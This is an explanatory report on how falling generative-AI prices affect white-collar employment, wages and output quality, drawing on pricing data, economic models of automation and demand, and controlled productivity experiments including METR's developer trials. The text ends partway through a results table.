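# Cheap AI output and white-collar work: effects on jobs, productivity and quality

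## What has become cheap, and how its effects are measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, program code, images and speech from written instructions. By late 2026 it can produce a usable draft, picture or small program for a few cents or a few dollars, where a person might charge tens or hundreds of dollars. Economists, software researchers and AI companies have studied, mostly for office work, how this affects the people who used to earn that money and the quality of the software, documents and pictures that everyone else uses. They disagree, partly about how cheap AI output is and partly about how to separate AI's effect on jobs from everything else that has affected them since 2022.

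### The price of a draft

AI companies mostly charge outside developers by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge one rate for the tokens a customer sends in (instructions and any documents) and a higher rate for the tokens the model writes back. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 at $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Anthropic, its main rival, charges the same $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for the model before, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. At the bottom of the range, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents and 50 cents. It also lists voice conversation at 5 cents a minute and transcription at under half a cent.

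A 1,000-word draft written from 2,000 tokens of instructions costs about 7 cents at the top rates and less than a tenth of a cent with Luna. Sellers also bill for the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which can multiply the cost several times, but the total is still small.

How fast the price of AI has fallen depends a good deal on what is held constant. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, holds performance constant. It finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On one multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% in early 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths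 of a cent. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score (66% a quarter) and about half as fast two years later, perhaps because the first seller can briefly charge a premium.

Other researchers estimate much slower price falls than Epoch's 13-fold, which is equivalent to 92% a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model capability and estimated that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used data from a marketplace that resells many companies' models and estimated a fall of about 70% a year.

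These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch tracks the cheapest model that can do a fixed task, while Zhu prices the whole market, including expensive models. Zhu found, as did Zhang and colleagues, that sellers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, so the gain comes from new models that do more for similar money. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price OpenAI cut by 80%. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company said the model matched the best of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task. An employer with a fixed task, such as sorting customer emails, can therefore get most of the steep price fall by switching models, but one who always wants the best model will see little change in the price per token. Zhu found that the average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly.

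None of these figures measures the cost of producing the output. The economist Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidy may explain part of the fall in price. This hardly matters to a buyer today, but it would matter to a firm that dismissed its staff on the assumption that the price would stay low.

### What the price leaves out

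A draft is worth little until somebody can use it. Someone has to write the instructions, someone has to read the result, and when the result is wrong someone has to repair it or start again. If *g* is the price of generation, *w* the hourly pay of the person in charge, *i* and *c* the hours that person spends on instructions and checking, *p* the share of drafts that fail, and *r* the hours it takes to redo one by hand, then the full cost of a usable draft is roughly

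*g* + *w* × (*i* + *c* + *p* × *r*)

In an invented example, an employee earns $40 an hour and needs two hours to write a draft alone, which costs $80. With AI, generating the draft costs 7 cents, writing the instructions takes six minutes and checking the result takes fifteen. If one draft in five fails and the employee has to write it alone after all, the average cost is about $30. Generation accounts for only 7 cents of that, so a further 13-fold fall in token prices would save the employer less than a dime. If the check takes an hour and half the drafts fail, the average cost is about $84, more than writing without AI. If the employer skips the check, the draft costs about $4, but whoever relies on it bears the errors. Much of the worry about quality is about this last case.

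The strongest models' work still needs checking. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tested six of these models in November 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees.

Generation can also stop being cheap when the job is long. An AI agent is a model that works in steps. It opens a file, runs a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. At each step the model normally has to reread the whole record of the job. Suppose each of 200 steps adds 2,000 tokens to the record. By the end the model has read about 40 million tokens, which would cost $320 at $8 per million. Sellers charge less for text that the model has already processed. Anthropic's rate is 20 cents per million, which cuts the cost of rereading to about $8. But Anthropic also advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work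 for days and direct hundreds of subagents, which are further copies of a model working on parts of the job. If 500 agents each did a 200-step run like this one, the rereading alone would cost about $4,000.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this burden will last, because recent training methods improve models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which users pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) counters that the cost of any particular feat falls quickly once a model has managed it. One OpenAI model needed 43 million output tokens to answer about 27% of the problems on a hard mathematics benchmark in April 2025. That December, a successor needed 5 million to do the same, at about a third of the cost. If the first AI able to copy a complicated web application can do it for $50,000, the job would cost $500 two years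 later at the fastest rate of decline Epoch considers plausible. Epoch adds that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest, so the real decline in cost may be slower.

Both can be right, since the newest capabilities are expensive in any given year while last year's get cheap. The price of a finished piece of ordinary work remains uncertain. Zhu tried to measure the cost per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen, but the data were thin. Zhu had only one measurement of token use, from mid-2026, and applied it to the earlier months.

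### The jobs and their exposure

Three groups of white-collar work recur in this research. In software, developers write new features, fix bugs and review one another's changes, while testers write test cases and try to reproduce faults that users report. Administrative work includes clerks, who enter records and keep calendars; customer service staff, who answer billing questions and issue refunds; and bookkeepers, who match invoices to payments and reconcile accounts at the end of the month. Product work means deciding what to make and presenting it to buyers. Product managers write requirements and summarize interviews with users, designers mock up screens and draw icons, and marketing and content staff write advertisements, product descriptions and articles.

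Some kinds of output are easier to check than others. A developer can test a program by running it, and a bookkeeper can compare an entry with the invoice, but no test will settle whether an advertisement is good.

Researchers score these jobs for AI exposure to decide which ones AI might change, and most begin from a list of tasks. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database breaks hundreds of occupations down into their tasks. In the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three co-authors had human raters and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task, with no loss of quality. In their middle measure, a task scores 1 if the model alone would be enough, one half if it would also take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three scoring 1, four scoring one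 half and three scoring 0, has an exposure of 0.5.

Another approach is to look at how people use AI. Since February 2025 Anthropic has published an Economic Index, for which it sorts conversations with its model Claude by the O*NET task they most resemble. It also separates automation use from complementary use, which it calls augmentation. A customer service agent who gives the model a complaint and sends its reply unchanged is automating the task, while one who writes the reply and asks the model to review it, or works through several versions with it, is using the model as a complement. In the first edition, 43% of the conversations were automation use and 57% were complementary use. The distinction is useful, but it describes conversations rather than employers' decisions. A clerk who has Claude do a whole report has automated a task but may still have the same job next year. The data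 also cover only Anthropic's customers.

The two approaches give different rankings. In a review of the research, Brookings, the Washington think tank, notes that several clerical and office occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use, and that exposure scores also differ from one another.

These scores do not measure or predict job losses. If AI halves the time a task takes, a bookkeeper could be given more work or be dismissed. A job consists of many tasks, and the ones AI doesn't do can limit output and still need a person. Lower prices may also increase demand, so employment could rise or fall. Many employers also make little use of AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that about 20% of firms in the US Census Bureau's survey use AI, and that most of those confine it to a few functions or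 use it infrequently.

### Comparing the exposed with the unexposed

After scoring occupations for exposure, researchers usually use difference-in-differences. Suppose a region has 1,000 bookkeepers, whose work is highly exposed to AI, and 1,000 electricians, whose work is not. Two years after a new AI tool arrives, there are 940 bookkeepers and 980 electricians. The 20 electrician jobs were lost for other reasons, perhaps a weak economy. Researchers assume that bookkeepers would also have lost 20 jobs without the tool, so they attribute the other 40 lost bookkeeping jobs, or 4 percentage points, to AI.

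The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool. Suppose that in the two years before it arrived, bookkeeping had shrunk by 5% and electrical work by 1%. The gap would already have been 4 points, and the estimate of AI's effect should be nearer zero. This is why careful researchers also plot the earlier years. AI can also affect the comparison group. If some bookkeepers retrain as electricians, or if building data centers for AI raises the demand for electricians, the gap overstates the harm to bookkeepers.

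Brookings lists other factors that could have changed employment in AI-exposed occupations since 2022. Employers may have over-hired in these occupations during the pandemic. The occupations may also be better suited to remote work, or differ from others in their exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of US workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. The difference is small, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were taking jobs. However, these figures are weak evidence about new graduates, the group many economists worry about, because unemployment by occupation leaves out people who have never held a job.

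### Kinds of evidence

Some researchers run controlled experiments that randomly give AI to some workers and not others, so a difference in speed or quality can be attributed to the tool. These trials tend to be short and cover single tasks, as SIEPR warns about its own compilation of them, and they don't measure hiring or firing. Other researchers have judges compare the AI's finished work with a professional's. The resulting automation rate helps show what a buyer could accept, but the judges aren't spending their own money.

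Researchers also use records of real work and sales. Software teams' systems log every pull request, and freelance marketplaces log jobs and fees, often over years. For books and images, researchers can track what buyers choose when many weaker, cheaper products enter the market. But a platform's records cover only what happens on it. When a client stops using a freelance site, the records don't show whether the client turned to AI, hired an employee or dropped the project.

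Company reports and surveys are the only direct source on why a firm cut or rehired staff, but the people behind them have a motive to give flattering reasons. As Brookings observes, a chief executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit to hiring too many people.

National statistics cover the whole workforce, but the main US household survey is too small for researchers to compare narrow age groups by exposure to AI. Payroll records are large enough, but they cover only one processor's clients. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used such records and found employment falling among young workers in exposed occupations, though other economists dispute the cause. Some researchers instead compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. This method gets closest to the employer's own decision, but firms that buy AI early may already have been growing faster, in which case their hiring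 is a poor guide to how AI will affect other firms.

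## Why cheaper output can raise or lower employment, and when lower quality sells

Exposure scores leave open whether cheaper output will raise or lower employment. Economists have worked out what decides the direction with fairly simple models.

### Tasks removed, tasks left and tasks added

The most widely used model comes from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, who summarized it in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019. They treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which directly reduces the need for workers (the displacement effect). It also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and firms need more people for the tasks machines haven't taken (the productivity effect). Over time people also find new tasks to do (the reinstatement effect). In the model, automation always reduces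 workers' share of the value produced, but it reduces the demand for workers only when the productivity effect is too small to offset the displacement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slow growth in US employment to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

Suppose an office report consists of five tasks, each of which takes a clerk half an hour at $40 an hour, so the report costs $100. If an AI tool takes over one task for $2 per report, the cost falls to $82. If the tool costs $19 per report, the cost falls only to $99. Either way, the clerks spend 20% less time on each report, and customers would have to order 25% more reports for the clerks to keep their hours. An 18% price cut might achieve that, but a 1% cut won't. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology like the $19 tool "so-so" because it is good enough to replace the worker but saves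 hardly any money.

With token prices of a few cents, most AI tools probably resemble the $2 one. If an employer also has to pay for checking, the cost may be much closer to $19, but the hours spent checking would then replace some of the lost hours.

The tasks that remain after automation can keep a whole occupation in demand. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they could. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products and that radiologists are in short supply. Someone still has to compare the scan with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is and sign the report. An aging population explains part of the shortage, so the shortage is poor evidence that AI created demand.

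Pay also depends on which tasks are left. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over after 1980. Accounting clerks lost the simpler parts of the job, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the parts that had required some training and kept the counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18. The number of stock and inventory clerks nearly tripled, from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

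Autor and Thompson explain this by how many people are qualified for the tasks that remain. When only the hard tasks remain, fewer people can do the job and they earn more, while if only the easy ones remain, more people can enter and pay falls. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations, but concede that accounting clerks might instead have declined because firms already had nearly all the bookkeeping they wanted.

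### How much more customers buy

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, built a theory of employment around that possibility. Let *a* be the hours of labor needed for one unit of output and *w* the hourly wage. If labor is the only cost and competition keeps the price down to cost, the price is *w* × *a*. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If *e* is constant, the quantity is proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*. Total hours are the hours per unit times the quantity:

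total hours ∝ *a* × (*w* × *a*)^(−*e*)

With the wage held fixed, this simplifies to

employment ∝ *a*^(1 − *e*)

Suppose AI halves the hours per unit, so *a* falls from 1 to 0.5. If competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving, the price also halves.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales, whole saving passed on | Change in employment, whole saving passed on | Change in employment, half the saving passed on |
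|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | −42% |
| 1 | +100% | 0% | −33% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | −23% |

When sellers pass the whole saving on to buyers, employment rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Above 1, as Bessen points out, faster technical progress creates jobs faster. The result also depends on competition. If sellers keep half of the saving as profit, as in the last column, the price falls by only a quarter and employment shrinks in all three cases. The elasticity would then have to be about 2.4 for employment to stay the same.

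The formula also treats AI as free. In the five-task report example, a free tool would cut the price to $80, and an elasticity of 1 would be just enough to preserve the clerks' hours. With the $2 tool, the elasticity would have to be 1.12. With the $19 tool, it would have to be about 22, far above anything Bessen found in the historical record.

Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand in three American industries. For cotton cloth it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Bessen's explanation is that buyers value some uses of a product much more than others. A first set of clothes is worth buying even when cloth is expensive, but curtains are worth buying only when it is cheap. While the price is high, each cut makes many more uses worthwhile, so sales rise a lot. Once people have cloth for nearly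 everything they want, another cut adds very few sales.

Employment in such an industry first rises and then falls. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies that the work required more than tripled. By 1958 the market was saturated. Further gains in output per hour, along with some competition from imports, reduced the number of production workers in the US cotton and synthetic weaving industry from over 300,000 to 16,000 by 2011.

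Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. They come from fitting a curve of an assumed shape to sales of three manufactured goods, and although the fit is close, office work may not follow the same path. Software may still be where cotton was in 1810, since many businesses want programs they can't afford. Bookkeeping is probably further along, because a company needs its accounts reconciled once a month however cheap that becomes. Advertising is harder to place, because a firm can always run more advertisements but can't make people look at them.

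Bessen's argument also holds only if people still do some of the work. If AI does an entire job, more demand for the product creates no demand for workers. Bessen thought this would be rare for ten or twenty years, partly because only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly through automation by 2010. But that record predates software that can write a program or a report on its own, so it is a weaker guide now.

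More elaborate models are less encouraging than the formula. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the formula predicts more jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. At 4 it rises by 0.7 points, and at 8 by a statistically insignificant 0.3. AI does about a third of the work in every case, but firms put it into new positions when demand lets them grow and otherwise into positions that people used to hold. At an elasticity of 1.5, about 60% of the lost jobs come from reduced hiring and the rest from layoffs. The exact thresholds depend on the simulation's assumptions about firms, but the result is a reason not to assume that an elasticity just above 1 protects jobs.

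The formula also covers one industry at a time and assumes that changes in that industry don't affect customers' incomes. If many industries replace workers at once, those workers have less to spend. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms therefore automate more than is good for them collectively, because each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only part of the lost spending. Bessen could ignore this effect because the industries he studied were small parts of the economy, but office work as a whole is much larger.

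### Weak links

The hope that cheaper work will lead to more work is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox applies to jobs only if demand responds strongly to price and the people who remain are hard to replace with more AI.

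Economists measure the second condition with the elasticity of substitution, which is a different quantity from the price elasticity of demand. It measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, applied the idea to software, where someone has to review and release the code that AI writes. With equal weights on the two parts, their formula is

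*Y* = [½ × *M*^*r* + ½ × *H*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*

*Y* is finished output, *M* is the part AI makes, *H* is the part people make, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimated *s* at 0.25 for software, which makes *r* equal to −3.

If *M* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is also 1. If AI doubles *M*, the bracket becomes ½ × ⅛ + ½, or 0.5625, and raising that to the power −⅓ gives 1.21, so output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies *M* by ten, output rises by 26%. Even an infinite amount of *M* would add only 26%, because the human part is a weak link. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, a tenfold increase in *M* would more than triple output, and output would have no upper limit.

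The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the paper was partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had become brittle in the cold. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, state the general rule that when tasks are complements, total output can't exceed that of the scarcest one. Jones (2026) gives a familiar example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

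The 26% ceiling depends on people spending the same hours on each part as before. Demirer and colleagues make this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and they note that in practice developers would shift their effort. If workers originally split their time equally between the two parts and can move freely between them, a tenfold increase in how fast they produce *M* lets them spend most of their time on *H*, and output roughly doubles. How close a firm gets to that depends on whether the people who used to write the drafts can do the reviewing, and junior programmers may not be able to.

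Weak links therefore make employment rise or fall by less. If output per worker rises by 26%, the hours per unit fall by about 21%. Under the demand formula, employment then falls by 11% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 12% at 1.5, much smaller changes than when AI halves the hours. But a weak link protects jobs only while it needs people. In Demirer and colleagues' model, an hour of human review can approve only a limited quantity of AI output. If AI improves until its work needs no review, that limit no longer applies and the reviewer's job disappears.

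### When a weaker version sells

An AI-made product is often worse than the one it replaces. Buying it still makes sense if the value lost to lower quality is smaller than the price saved minus the cost of checking it.

Suppose a shop pays $200 for a set of product descriptions written by a person, and they are worth $300 to the shop. An AI version costs $10 to generate and $40 to check, so it saves the shop $150. The shop does at least as well with the AI version if that version is worth $150 or more, half the value of the original.

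The lower price also attracts buyers whom the old one kept out. Imagine 300 shops in three equal groups:

- The first 100 shops value the human version at $300 and the AI version at $120. They keep hiring people, because a gain of $100 beats a gain of $70.
- Another 100 shops also value the human version at $300 but the AI version at $180. They switch, because AI leaves them $130 ahead.
- The last 100 shops value the human version at only $160, so they used to buy nothing. An AI version worth $96 to them costs $50, and they start buying.

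Before AI, shops bought 200 sets, all written by people. Now they buy 300, of which 200 are AI versions. Average quality has fallen and total use has risen by half. No shop is worse off, but the writers are, because most sets now need little human work. If a human version takes five hours at $40 an hour and checking an AI version takes one hour, the total work falls from 1,000 hours to 700. Something similar has happened with books on Amazon. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that language models tripled new releases while average quality fell.

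The rule works when the buyer knows what the AI version is worth, which is hard to judge when errors are rare and expensive. Suppose one unchecked draft in 200 contains a mistake that costs $20,000, such as a wrong price that the shop has to honor. The expected loss is $100 per draft, which wipes out the advantage of the AI version for the shops that switched. A $40 check is worth paying for if it catches at least 40% of these errors. But a shop that has used 50 drafts without checking has a 78% chance of having had no such error, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of money. When the cost falls on customers or another department, the buyer has even less reason to check.

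Buyers may also be unable to tell good work from bad before they pay, a problem the economist George Akerlof analyzed in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose shops can't tell a human version worth $300 from an unchecked AI version worth $150 that is sold as human work. If half the versions on sale are AI, the average one is worth $225, and a shop will still pay the $200 that a human writer needs. If three quarters are AI, the average is worth $187.50, so no shop will pay $200 and honest writers leave the market, even though many shops would pay that much for human work if they could identify it.

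Bad work can also hurt good sellers by making their work harder to find. The University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* describes a theoretical model by Tianxin Zou and two colleagues, in which AI lets beginners publish large amounts of mediocre material on online platforms. In the model, this material congests recommendation systems, which hurts both audiences and professionals, but both can gain when the AI tools become good enough. Until then, Zou recommends that platforms label AI content so that people who want professional work can find it directly. A label would help only if sellers applied it honestly or platforms could detect AI content themselves.

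### Why entry-level work may go first

Codified knowledge is written down, such as the rules of a programming language, standard contract clauses and the steps for closing a month's accounts. Tacit knowledge is learned through practice and hard to explain fully, such as knowing which customer complaint is about to become a lawsuit. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. The economist Luis Garicano, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), argues that AI makes codified knowledge cheap but can do little with local knowledge. His example is a factory's head of engineering, who has to choose and arrange machines, hire people, and negotiate with workers and bosses.

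If that is right, beginners lose work first because they do the routine tasks. They may also lose their training, which those tasks pay for. As Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a firm that pays to train a junior risks losing that person to a rival, so firms have juniors bring in revenue while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts, which covers the associate's salary and training. Once AI can review the contracts, the firm has much less reason to hire the associate.

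*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this by comparing the output of a fully trained worker with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than *e* times as much (the mathematical constant, about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that ratio, the guarantee fails. Seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can end the career path altogether.

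In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo described this as a race between a floor and a ceiling. AI raises the floor because juniors have to know more to be useful, and it raises the ceiling because experts produce more with AI. Suppose that a novice who can just beat AI produces $100 of legal work an hour and a fully trained lawyer with AI produces $300. The ratio is 3, and the firm still wants to train novices. If AI improves until the novice has to produce $150 to beat it and the lawyer produces $375, the ratio falls to 2.5. The firm may then no longer want to train novices, even though its lawyers are more productive.

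Automating entry-level work may leave the next generation less skilled and slow economic growth. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn by doing routine tasks alongside experts. Because beginners have no savings to pay for training, firms automate more entry-level work than is good for the economy in the long run. Ide calculates that, from a baseline of 2%, automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. At 30%, the slower growth would cancel a one-time productivity gain of 7% within twenty years. Ide offers these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that about two thirds of growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge, and they leave out anything AI might contribute to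 new discoveries.

David Autor (2024) makes the opposing case in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, arguing that AI could let people with less training do work that now belongs to doctors, lawyers and software engineers. Ordinary computers made information easy to get, which mostly helped professionals who already knew what to do with it. AI can also support decisions, so someone with a basic grounding in law might draft documents that used to need a lawyer. Autor says good use of AI could achieve this, but that he isn't predicting it will.

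Part of the disagreement is about what AI is good at. Garicano thinks it makes written-down knowledge cheap. Autor thinks nearly the reverse. He argues that older computers followed rules while AI learns tacit skills from examples, and in 2024 he considered it unreliable with facts. Ide's model allows for Autor's view. In it, AI assistants that offer expert-like advice make up for some of the lost training, but they also give beginners less reason to put effort into learning.

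Autor compares AI to a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is dangerous for an amateur. His argument covers workers who already have some training and experience, and Garicano, Rayo and Ide doubt that firms will keep providing either. Rayo suggests that trainees could accept lower pay for longer, governments could subsidize training, or universities could teach students until they add more than AI does alone. Even if Autor is right, access to better work may not raise pay. After computers took over the skilled part of inventory clerks' work, there were far more clerks, and they earned less.

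## Controlled experiments on speed and quality

Researchers can test part of Autor's argument with controlled experiments. In the early experiments, people worked faster with AI and usually did better work, and those who started out weak gained most. Later results are more mixed. Experienced programmers took longer with AI but believed it saved them time, and many illustrators used it to finish early.

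### The first experiments

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarizes four early studies that still shape expectations of how much AI helps. In the oldest, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals short writing assignments typical of office work, and gave some of them ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users finished 0.83 standard deviations faster (a measure of how much results vary between people) and wrote texts that were 0.45 standard deviations better. If the results follow a bell curve, the average ChatGPT user was faster than about 80% of the people without it and wrote a better text than about two thirds of them.

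Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and gave answers that graders rated more than 40% better. Consultants who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

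The researchers also set a task they expected the model to get wrong. The consultants had to advise a company about its brands, using a spreadsheet whose figures were misleading unless they also read the interview notes. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", because AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. A consultant therefore can't easily tell which drafts need a careful check.

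Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced software that suggested replies during chats. The firm gave it to agents in stages, and the researchers compared agents who had it with agents still waiting. The rollout was not randomized, so the results could partly reflect how managers chose who went first. Agents with the software resolved 15% more issues an hour. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. One likely reason is that the software spread the habits of the best agents, who had the least to learn from it.

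*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a later field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The researchers measured speed, customers' ratings and repeat requests separately because a count of issues per hour can hide poor answers if customers have to ask again.

The largest early gain was in programming. In a 2023 experiment, 95 developers wrote a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the developer types, finished about 56% faster. Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work in three randomized experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests, and less experienced developers gained more.

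In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object to both kinds of evidence. Writing a basic web server is unlike most software work, and a model's training data probably includes many examples of it. Pull request counts can rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

### Workers with less education

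The consultants, support agents and developers in the early experiments had all been hired for their jobs, so those experiments mostly compare people of fairly similar ability. To compare people who differ more, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 in late 2025 and divided them by whether they had finished at least half of a degree after high school. Participants received an email from a fictional boss, read several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1. The experiment took 21 minutes on average, and the best-performing third earned gift cards worth about $18, more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage.

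AI raised the scores of the less educated group by 1.24 standard deviations and those of the more educated group by 0.83. This cut the more educated group's lead from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. Chat logs help explain the remaining lead, as they show that the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organized their work with the assistant somewhat better.

Participants then explained the root cause of the problem without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and less educated users did slightly better. People who relied heavily on AI with little effort had still written strong email replies, but only those who combined heavy use with sustained effort did much better in the follow-up. Participants chose their own level of effort, so the comparison doesn't prove that effort caused the difference. Still, a real manager who saw only the emails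 would have had trouble telling which employees understood the problem.

### Slower while feeling faster

Becker and Rush work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Their trial avoids the problems they saw in earlier ones. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were on average ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

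Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers listed their tasks before the flip, using AI could not change how they divided up the work and so inflate the results. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. From February to June 2025 the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

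Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts for forecasts. On average, the economists expected AI to save 39% of the time and the machine learning experts expected it to save 38%.

The developers' forecasts for single tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time those tasks took. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt quicker.

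Becker and colleagues recorded the developers' screens and labeled what they were doing in intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing AI output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. The researchers found evidence for five of 21 possible causes of the slowdown: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. Lack of practice with Cursor is a weaker explanation, since developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount. The quality of the pull requests looked much the same with and without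 AI.

The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 16 developers. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a good deal.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

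| Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, second trial | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, second trial | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

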